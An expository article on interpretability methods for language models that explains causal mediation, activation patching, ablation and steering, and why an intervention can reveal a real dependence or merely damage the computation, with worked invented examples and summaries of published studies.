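# Causal mediation or damage: what interventions on a language model's internals show

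## What does it mean for an internal state to mediate a model's output?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and scores every word in its vocabulary by how well that word would continue the text. To produce the scores, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how models arrive at their outputs, often change some of these numbers while the model runs and observe the effect on the scores. If the scores change, the altered numbers had some influence on them, but it is harder to tell what kind. A different top-scoring word could mean that the numbers carried information the model normally uses, or that altering them broke the computation.

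### From text to scores

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the phrase "The keys near the cabinet" has five token positions. At each position, the model looks up a list of numbers for the token and adds a second list that marks the position. According to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), a small model typically has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and uses about 768 numbers per position.

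These numbers are the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that each position keeps from the first layer to the last. Every layer adds to it twice:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The term $a_\ell$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and $f_\ell$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the framework behind this description, and much later work uses it. An activation is any set of numbers the model computes at one layer and one position. GPT-2 Small, an old model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each residual stream vector, so the residual stream alone takes 5 × 12 × 768 = 46,080 values for this five-token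 phrase.

The scores for the next word come from the last position only, here the position of "cabinet". In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the entire text, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model normalises the final vector at that position and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this fact to trace a single word's logit back to its sources.

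"The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key near the cabinet" should continue with "is". The two texts differ only at position two. The internal states at position one are the same in every layer, because the model computes them without access to later words. Before the first layer, the whole difference is therefore at position two, but after the last layer, only the state at position five is used to predict the next word. Somewhere in between, attention has to carry the difference from position two to position five. An experimenter would like to find out where this happens and what form the difference takes.

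The usual measure is the logit difference $D$, which is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as evidence that a verb comes next, cancels out. Softmax divides the exponentials of both scores by the same total, so $D$ is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that $D$ is +3 for the "keys" phrase and −2 for the "key" phrase. Then "are" is about 20 times as probable as "is" after the "keys" phrase, and "is" is about 7 times as probable as "are" after the "key" phrase. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) found a similar asymmetry in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, where GPT-2 favored the right verb form over the wrong one more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones.

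### Ablation, overwriting and steering

Take one internal state, the residual stream at "cabinet" after layer 8 of 12. A researcher can interfere with it in several ways.

Ablation removes what the state contributes. The researcher sets the state to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on an unrelated text, and the remaining four layers compute the output using that replacement.

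Overwriting, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, replaces the state with one from another run. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The key near the cabinet" and saves the state at "cabinet" after layer 8. The researcher then runs the model on "The keys near the cabinet" and writes in the saved state at the same layer and position. The first run is the donor and the second is the recipient. The states at the four earlier positions stay as they were in the recipient, so from layer 9 onwards the model works from the donor's state at "cabinet" and the recipient's states at the earlier positions.

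Steering adds a vector to the existing state instead of replacing it. In this example, the vector could be the average state after singular subjects minus the average state after plural ones, multiplied by a strength the researcher picks.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a hard intervention as fixing a variable to a constant, whatever its inputs are. Setting a state to zero and writing in a donor's state are both hard interventions. Steering is different, because the result still depends on what the model had computed there. It fits a wider class of interventions in the paper's theory, which turn an old mechanism into a new one.

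### Mediators and indirect effects

A mediator is an internal state through which a difference in the input produces a difference in the output. For a state to mediate the effect of changing "keys" to "key", the new word has to change the state, and that change in the state has to change the model's output scores.

Probing and ablation, two popular methods, each test only half of this. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict, say, the subject's number from the activations. If it succeeds, the state differs between singular and plural phrases, but Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) object in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a representation may hold information by coincidence, without the model using it. Ablation can show that the scores depend on the state, but the value it writes in has no particular link to the change from "keys" to "key". An overwrite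 from a well-chosen donor tests both halves, because the new value is the one the changed phrase produces.

The mathematics comes from the study of cause and effect in medicine and social science. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared at a conference in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin that has its own effect on the disease. To measure how much of the drug's benefit comes through the aspirin, Pearl proposes withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they *would have taken* under the drug. The remaining improvement is the natural indirect effect.

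For the two phrases, let $Z$ be the state at "cabinet" after layer 8. The total effect of changing the phrase is

$$TE = D(\textit{key}) - D(\textit{keys})$$

and the natural indirect effect through $Z$ is

$$NIE = D(\textit{keys};\ Z \leftarrow Z_{\textit{key}}) - D(\textit{keys})$$

$D(\textit{keys})$ and $D(\textit{key})$ are the logit differences in two ordinary runs. $Z_{\textit{key}}$ is the state from the donor run. The first term of the second formula is therefore the logit difference in an overwritten run, where the model gets the "keys" phrase but the one state is replaced with the state from the "key" run. Suppose this difference is −1.

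| Phrase | State written in at "cabinet" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| The keys near the cabinet | none | +3 |
| The key near the cabinet | none | −2 |
| The keys near the cabinet | from the "key" run | −1 |

The total effect is −2 − 3 = −5, and the indirect effect is −1 − 3 = −4. The natural direct effect is the effect of changing the phrase while keeping the state as it was. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total effect in linear models, but transformers are not linear.

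Published figures often look much larger than these because Vig and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues use ratios of probabilities. In an example about gender stereotypes from Vig and colleagues, GPT-2 assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the second ratio divided by the first, minus one, which gives 92.6. On that scale, the invented change of 5 in the logit difference would be about 147.

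Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so estimates of the natural indirect effect usually rest on assumptions. A researcher can run a language model on the same text as often as needed, under any intervention, which Vig and colleagues count as a major advantage. The −4 would therefore be exact, but only as a measure of what happened in the overwritten run, and ordinary text might never produce the mixture of states in that run.

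Finlayson and colleagues ran almost this experiment. They built 300 phrases, such as "The mother behind the cars", for each of six sentence structures, switched the subject between singular and plural, and measured the indirect effect of single neurons (individual entries in a state). When the verb directly follows the subject, the indirect effects of the strongest neurons rose from layer to layer. When other words separate the subject and verb, these effects peaked at the very start and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were close to zero almost everywhere, so the effects in the trained model came from training. This control does not show what the neurons contribute in the trained model, or whether altering them disturbed something else.

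Finlayson and colleagues take the two patterns as a sign of two separate agreement mechanisms, but part of the contrast may come from where they altered neurons. Their approach follows that of Vig and colleagues, who altered neurons at the position of the swapped word. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, then when the verb directly follows the subject, the subject is the last position and its late layers feed directly into the scores. When other words come between them, the final layer at the subject's position cannot affect the scores, so its indirect effect must be zero however the model handles agreement.

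### Four explanations of one changed output

In the overwritten run, the logit difference went from +3 to −1 and "is" overtook "are". The state at "cabinet" may well hold the subject's number. If it does, the last four layers would have used the number just as they do in any sentence, and the result would have stopped at −1, short of the donor's −2, because those layers could still draw on the untouched state at "keys".

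But the overwrite may also have done damage. After it, the state at "cabinet" fits a singular subject and the state at "keys" fits a plural one, a combination that may never have occurred in training. The later layers might then fail to determine whether the verb should be singular or plural, and the model might fall back on the scores it would give without any information about the subject. "Is" is more common than "are", so −1 is a plausible fallback. Overwriting with some other mismatched state might have produced the same result.

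Alternatively, the answer may have come through a hidden pathway, one that ordinary inputs don't activate. A neuron that is inactive on normal text might respond to the mismatch and happen to make "is" more likely.

The last possibility is that the overwrite also carried over broader context. It replaced all 768 numbers in the state, and the donor and recipient may have differed in more than whether the subject was singular or plural. After layer 8, the state may already contain a partly formed preference for the word "is". This differs from information that the subject is singular, which would also help the model choose between "rusts" and "rust". A less closely matched donor, such as "The dog by the river", would also carry over the topic of its sentence. In the extreme case, overwriting the state at the last position after the last layer copies the donor's scores completely. The indirect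 effect then equals the total effect for any two texts, so the researcher learns nothing about grammar from the result.

So a result of −1 fits all four explanations, and even a result of exactly −2 would not have shown which is right. The explanations can also be true together. Part of the shift of −4 might come from the subject's number and the rest from damage, and we can't tell how much comes from each using the logit difference alone.

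### What "faithful" means

Whichever of these explanations is correct, writing this vector into this place lowered the logit difference by 4. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model's output. The explanations differ in what the experiment shows about runs without an intervention. A finding is faithful when the intervention reveals a dependence that also operates in the unaltered model.

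A hidden pathway clearly fails this test. Damage is less clear-cut, because the state may also matter in normal runs, but the experiment has not shown what it contributes. If the state held a preference for "is", the experiment has revealed a real dependence, but it has been mislabeled.

Geiger and colleagues ask when a simple, readable algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of a network, and they warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to its workings. In their approach, causal abstraction, the researcher first commits to a hypothesis. For the running example, the algorithm could have one intermediate variable, the subject's number, and output "are" if it is plural and "is" if it is singular. The researcher pairs this variable with the state at "cabinet" after layer 8 and makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. In the algorithm, setting the variable to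 singular while the input contains "keys" gives "is". In the network, the overwrite also made "is" more likely than "are", so the two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of texts, on which the algorithm and the network agree.

This is stricter than an indirect effect, which measures how much of an effect passes through a state but not what the state carries. The invented run would still count as an agreement under all four explanations, so high accuracy is stronger evidence when the pairs tested are more varied.

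### From mediation analysis to a survey of mediators

Interventions on language models are older than the mediation framework. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) dates the first hints of the current wave to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to force neurons on or off and to modify activations with the help of probes. In 2020, Vig and colleagues added a systematic way to score each neuron and attention head by its indirect effect. They found that intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them together. Results like this made it look feasible to trace a behaviour to a small part of a network.

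Causal abstraction developed alongside causal mediation analysis from about 2021, and the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues combines the two. It treats mediation as a chain of three variables (input, mediator and output). It also describes ablation, overwriting and steering in the same terms, though this does not make them interchangeable as evidence.

Mueller and colleagues, whose survey appeared in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, sort studies by the kind of mediator each one picks. Whole layers are few enough to test one by one but hard to interpret. Single neurons and attention heads are finer-grained, but many of them have no clear meaning, and large models contain too many neurons to test them all. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in activation space, which can span many neurons. Overwriting one direction carries over less unwanted context than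 overwriting a whole state. However, researchers must first find the direction, usually by training an extra tool, and Mueller and colleagues caution that what the tool finds may not be faithful to the original model.

They also write that finding influential components is not enough to understand a mechanism, and that the replacement value strongly affects which components look influential. They regard setting a component's value to zero, adding noise to it, and replacing it with a value from another text as conceptually distinct operations that reveal different components.

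## Why does breaking a behaviour not show what the removed part did?

Every ablation replaces a component's output with another value, so the size of the resulting drop in performance depends on both what the component contributed and what the researcher put in its place. If a model stops preferring "are" after plural subjects when one attention head is ablated, that does not by itself show that the head carried the subject's number.

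### What each ablation writes in

Zero ablation removes everything the component contributed, including any part that is the same on every text. Many components never output anything close to zero, so zero is not a neutral value.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average across many texts, which keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies from text to text. The average may still be a value the component never produces. For example, if a head writes +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, and both are equally common, the mean is 0.

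Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another text, chosen at random. The component does at least produce this value, but for the wrong text. If the researcher replaces the head's output on "The keys near the cabinet" with its output on "The dog by the river", the later layers receive false information that the subject is singular. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a text that differs from the original only in the feature under study, so it is the same kind of overwrite as putting the "key" state into the "keys" run.

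Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add one more method. They write in the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, A \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $M(x;\, A \leftarrow a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

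They want such a constant because performance can drop for two reasons, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about this particular text that the old value held and the later layers needed. Spoofing inserts false information through the new value. The later layers may then process the text as if it were a different one, or the false information may clash with the true information elsewhere in the model and produce a state unlike any in training.

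Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all write a value that doesn't depend on the input text, so all four delete the same information. If one hurts the model more than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation always gives the smallest loss of the four. Resample ablation, for example, draws its constant at random, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

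Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which GPT-2 Small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. For a typical component, then, about nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation came from the zeros rather than the missing information. Even the remaining tenth may include some spoofing, because any constant may convey something to the later layers.

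### A constant offset that looks essential

Inferring what a component did from the effect of removing it can be badly misleading, as in this small invented model. One component adds 4 to a certain entry of the residual stream at "cabinet", whatever the text is, so its output contains no information about the subject. Other components add 1 to the same entry if the subject is plural and subtract 1 if it is singular. A later neuron outputs the amount by which the entry exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't. The logit difference is 2.5 times the neuron's output, minus 2.

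With a plural subject the entry is 5, the neuron outputs 2, and the logit difference is +3. With a singular subject the entry is 3, the neuron outputs 0, and the logit difference is −2.

| Ablation of the constant component | Value written in | "The keys near the cabinet" | "The key near the cabinet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | +3 | −2 |
| zero | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| mean, resample | 4 | +3 | −2 |

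Zero ablation leaves the entry at +1 or −1, so the neuron never exceeds its threshold and the model always outputs "is". Singular sentences are unaffected but every plural sentence fails, which makes the component look like a detector of plural subjects. Mean ablation makes it look useless, because the component's output is constant and replacing it with its average changes nothing. Optimal ablation also doesn't hurt performance here, because the replacement value can be 4.

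Both results are correct. The later neuron depends on the 4 being there, and the 4 contains nothing about the subject. A researcher makes an error only by treating this dependence on the 4 as evidence of what the 4 contains.

This may be a problem in real models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones off-distribution, since all of them share one residual stream. When the researchers cut a model down to the parts it needs for a task, they had to keep more components to maintain good performance if they used zero ablation.

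### When later layers compensate

The opposite error is to ablate a component the model uses, see little change, and call it unimportant. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gave the clearest early evidence of how this can happen, using GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. It identified "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and "backup name mover" heads, which normally don't but start to when the regular ones are ablated.

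McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts (for example, which sport Honus Wagner played). They measured each layer's direct effect and total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct effect and may also break later layers.

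In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top word's score also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method of switching off random units that had earlier been guessed to teach models to cope with missing parts.

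In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads rather than whole layers, and general text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text, and for heads in other model families. On average it made up for only part of the lost direct effect, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

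Rushing and Nanda trace part of this apparent repair to rescaling. Before computing the scores, the model divides the final vector by a factor proportional to its length. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the factor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this number as a rough guide.

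The other mechanism they describe is anti-erasure. Some neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes, and this cancelling stops when the head's output is removed. A few neurons often account for much of the anti-erasure, but which neurons these are varies from token to token. For one head, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Anti-erasure and a true backup can produce identical ablation results, although they imply different things about the head. The head adds 1.0 to the correct word's logit in both of the invented cases in the next table.

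| | Head | Later component | Sum | Change under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, normal run | +1.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Backup, normal run | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

With erasure, the small drop of 0.3 accurately measures the head's net contribution in the normal run. If there is a backup instead, the head supplies the whole 1.0 in the normal run, and the ablation understates its contribution. How to interpret a small drop therefore depends heavily on which of the two happens in real models.

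### Standing counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent repair is opposition that was already present before the deletion. They object that earlier work relied on deletion, which tests only one point and so can't distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore vary the intervention in steps.

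Their task is to judge a statement as true or false, and each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In each of four models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), they found one or two "core" neurons responsible for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. If $a$ is a core neuron's value on a statement and $a'$ its value on the partner, then $m = (a + a')/2$ is the midpoint and $\Delta = a' - a$ the contrast. Writing in any value $v$ amounts to a dose

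$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The neuron's normal value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the partner's value −1.

Standard ablations also apply a dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron has a value of 2 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/4 = +2, which is more of the normal signal than before. On the false statement, the contrast has the opposite sign, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2, which overshoots a complete reversal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can still be large for a pair with a small contrast.

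Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons) contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Between +1 and −1, the contribution $E$ of a direction $r$ follows a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

They call a direction a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, because it pulls against the core's signal, and a relay if its slope is positive. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. A component that stayed inactive until the signal was gone would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

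One Qwen neuron shows this pattern. In the normal model it contributes −5.7 to the logit margin, against the right verdict. As the dose falls, this contribution shrinks to zero, and under strong doses the neuron contributes +8.7 in favour of the right verdict. Its role may not have changed, because opposing a reversed signal favours the original answer. Slopes also tend to be steeper for directions whose input weights align better with what the core neuron writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

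They also re-examined the IOI heads in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach follow the straight line, and all seven are counterweights.

This is good evidence that standing opposition exists and can be mistaken for repair, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers picked the 81 directions for their connection to words like "true" and "false", so the 52 counterweights don't indicate how common such neurons are in general. The researchers also did not rerun the Chinchilla experiments. Their finding that renormalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked and Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30% can both be right, because swapping a neuron's value for its partner's need not shorten the final vector the way removing a head does.

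Some independent support comes from runs without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated, −1 exactly opposite). The pattern was missing early in training and appeared later, so the models learn it. It is probably not the mechanism behind the counterweights or the backup heads, though. It links neighbouring layers, whereas one of Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights in Gemma sits ten layers after its core neuron, and the backup heads were found in GPT-2, which doesn't show the pattern at all.

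### Removing a direction

Researchers often want to remove one property and leave the rest of a state alone. To do this, they take a difference of average states, as in steering (with the property minus without it), and scale it to a vector $u$ of length one. Directional ablation then removes the part of each state $h$ that lies along $u$:

$$h \mapsto h - s\,(h \cdot u)\,u$$

A strength of $s = 1$ removes that part exactly. Setting $s = 3$ reverses its sign and doubles its size instead of removing it.

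Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, work out what this does after the last layer, where only the normalisation and the final matrix remain. The edited model ranks the possible next words by

$$\ell(h) - s\sqrt{d}\;\kappa(h)\, f$$

where $\ell(h)$ are the original scores, $d$ is the number of entries in the state, and $f$ is a fixed list that gives the effect of $u$ on each word's score. Only $\kappa(h)$, the cosine of the angle between the state and $u$, depends on the text. Directional ablation here amounts to adding the same bias every time, in varying amounts.

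A cosine measures angles from the origin, and the states all lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction. In an invented example with two numbers per state, ordinary stories have the state (10, 0) and happy ones (11, 1). The difference is (1, 1), so $u$ is about (0.71, 0.71). The part along $u$ is 8.5 for happy stories, but it is also 7.1 for ordinary ones. The edit therefore affects both almost equally, because half of the squared length of $u$ comes from the first number, which is large for all the stories. Depending on the model, such an edit can barely affect its target or damage everything. If the bias grows larger than the spread of the model's own scores, the same few words score highest at every step and the text becomes repetitive.

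Dang and Ngo remove the shared part from $u$ first, which leaves (0, 1) in the example. They tested this correction on directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear, which they extracted from stories that imply an emotion without naming it. These directions overlapped with the shared direction by at most 0.37, less than in the invented example, but the overlap still mattered. In Qwen2.5-3B, the uncorrected "happy" direction changed the predicted next word at 31% of positions in happy stories and at 37% in stories about the other emotions. The correction cut these figures to 15% in happy stories and 13% in the others.

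Neither version removed emotions well. At $s = 1$, across three models and all four emotions, words for the emotion became 17% rarer, but the share of stories in which the judge found the emotion fell by only 2.9 percentage points. At $s = 3$, for happiness, sadness and fear, the corrected version removed 60% of the emotion's words and lowered that share by 19 points. The uncorrected version's slightly larger drop of 21 points does not show better removal, because Gemma-2-9B had begun to loop on emotion words, so their average frequency went up by 470%.

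By contrast, the "angry" direction separated angry stories from the others but represented punctuation rather than anger. In all eight models, it mostly affected closing quotation marks after exclamations and questions, because angry characters in these stories shout. When Dang and Ngo ablated it, the characters stopped shouting and the narration expressed the anger instead. The judge found about as much anger as before, and in Qwen2.5-7B angry words became more frequent.

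### When the score improves

An ablation can also improve a score without improving the processing behind it. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, identified neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that are specific to Hindi in its own script and not to Hindi in Latin letters. They replaced the values of these neurons with their averages on English text and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity fell to 0.31 of its normal level, compared with 0.97 when they replaced random neurons.

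The researchers read the model's output and found that it had switched to fluent English after losing its Hindi neurons. Judged by perplexity alone, it would have seemed three times better at Hindi. The switch best explains that score if perplexity was measured on the model's own output, since a drift towards English should make a fixed Hindi sentence harder to predict. In the larger Llama-3-8B, replacing the corresponding neurons raised perplexity to 7.74 times its normal level. Both results show that the neurons matter for Hindi, but neither number alone shows that the choice of language changed.

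### What a selective deficit supports

Verma and colleagues also found a more conventional deficit in the same study. When they zeroed the Hindi neurons that they had identified in both normal text and text with shuffled word order, perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its normal level. Zeroing the Hindi neurons specific to normal word order raised it to only 1.08 times, and zeroing random neurons raised it to 1.06 times. The damage therefore depends on which neurons they zero, and they conclude that the first group is necessary for stable language modelling.

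The experiment supports a specific claim of dependence, that Llama-3.2-1B predicts Hindi much worse when these neurons are set to zero in every layer at once. It does not establish that the neurons hold information about the sentence at hand. They might instead supply a steady level of activity that later layers need to handle Hindi at all, like the constant 4 in the invented model. Replacing each neuron's value with its average on Hindi text would help separate these possibilities, because it keeps the steady level and removes only what varies from sentence to sentence. If perplexity then stayed near normal, zeroing the neurons would still damage Hindi prediction, but the case that they carry sentence-specific information would be much weaker.

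## How can an intervention produce the right answer by the wrong route?

An overwrite avoids one weakness of ablation, because the model itself computed the value that the researcher writes in. But researchers often replace only part of a state, such as a few neurons or one direction, and keep the rest from the recipient. Each part is natural, but the combination may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any state that ordinary text produces. The later layers still turn it into an answer, which may match the researcher's prediction even if it came by a route the model never normally uses.

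### Two natural states can make an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose that a state consists of two numbers and that the states for singular subjects fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. The donor lies on the right edge, at $c + (r, 0)$, and the recipient on the top edge, at $c + (0, r)$. Taking the first number from the donor and the second from the recipient gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

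$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

Both subjects were singular, yet the mixture lies 41% further from the centre than any singular state can.

Many swaps stay inside the disc, but with enough pairs, some will leave it. Grant and colleagues prove the same for every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Only in such a box can each number take any of its values regardless of the others, so in any other convex shape a swap can produce a combination that lies outside the shape.

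### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to look for a direction that carries a given variable. As in causal abstraction, the researcher starts with a hypothetical algorithm, here the one whose intermediate variable is the subject's number. The researcher also chooses where to look, such as the last position after layer 8, and how many dimensions the variable should occupy (here, one).

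Take "The keys near the cabinet" as the recipient and "The dog by the river" as the donor. DAS multiplies both states by a matrix $R$, a rotation that describes them along new axes. It replaces the recipient's first rotated number with the donor's and then rotates the result back:

$$\hat h = R^{-1}\big[(I - S)\,R\,h_{\text{recipient}} + S\,R\,h_{\text{donor}}\big]$$

Here $S$ keeps the first number and sets the others to zero, and $I - S$ does the reverse. The remaining layers run on $\hat h$.

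When the subject's number is set to singular, the algorithm gives "is" as the counterfactual next word. Training uses gradient descent over many pairs of phrases to adjust $R$ so that the counterfactual word becomes more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the trained rotation on new pairs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree.

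With one dimension, the whole operation reduces to a shift along a single direction $v$ of length one:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{recipient}} + (p_{\text{donor}} - p_{\text{recipient}})\,v$$

where $p$ is the position of each state along $v$. The training objective depends only on the answer. A direction that works by pushing the state somewhere new scores as well as one that the model really uses.

### How far real interventions stray

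Grant and colleagues compared natural states with states altered by three methods. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between two average states, as in steering. They tested it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 contexts and four token positions. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that encodes a state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuilds it from them. They tested this on 2,000 states from layer 25 of the same model. The third, Boundless DAS, is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They tested it on 1,000 states from a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

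Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance to compare the altered states with natural ones. This is roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a second natural sample was. This was true in the autoencoder test even though they changed no features and only took the state apart and rebuilt it. They stress that this establishes only that the states diverge, and that the findings obtained with these methods may still be correct.

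### The dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how swapping activations along one direction can produce the right answer through neurons that normally contribute nothing. This can happen when that direction combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but has the same value on all ordinary inputs.

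Let the first neuron be disconnected and the second dormant, so that the recipient's state is $(x, 0)$ and the donor's is $(x', 0)$. Swapping either neuron alone does nothing, since the later layers ignore the first and the second has the same value in both runs. Now swap along the diagonal between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The two states lie at $x/\sqrt2$ and $x'/\sqrt2$ along this direction, so the new state is

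$$(x, 0) + \frac{x' - x}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt2} = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2}\right)$$

The difference between the runs came entirely from the disconnected neuron, but the swap wrote half of that difference into the dormant neuron, where it can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues build this into a three-neuron network. The network copies its input $x$ into the first and third neurons and leaves the second at 0. Its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals $x$ in a normal run. To match the running example, let $x$ be +3 for "keys" and −2 for "key", and let the output be the logit difference.

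| Overwritten in the "keys" run | Resulting state | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 0, 3) | +3 |
| first neuron | (−2, 0, 3) | +3 |
| second neuron | (3, 0, 3) | +3 |
| first and second neurons | (−2, 0, 3) | +3 |
| diagonal of the first and second | (0.5, −2.5, 3) | −2 |
| third neuron | (3, 0, −2) | −2 |

The diagonal swap gives exactly the donor's −2, as swapping the third neuron does. But the third neuron, which normally carries the signal, still holds the +3 of a plural subject. The second neuron outweighs the third by taking a value it never takes on ordinary inputs. Overwriting one direction within the first two neurons therefore changes the answer, even though overwriting both neurons completely does not.

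### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model by returning to indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In that task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and the name mover heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The feed-forward network of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and *Interpretability in the Wild* had found that it contributes little to the task.

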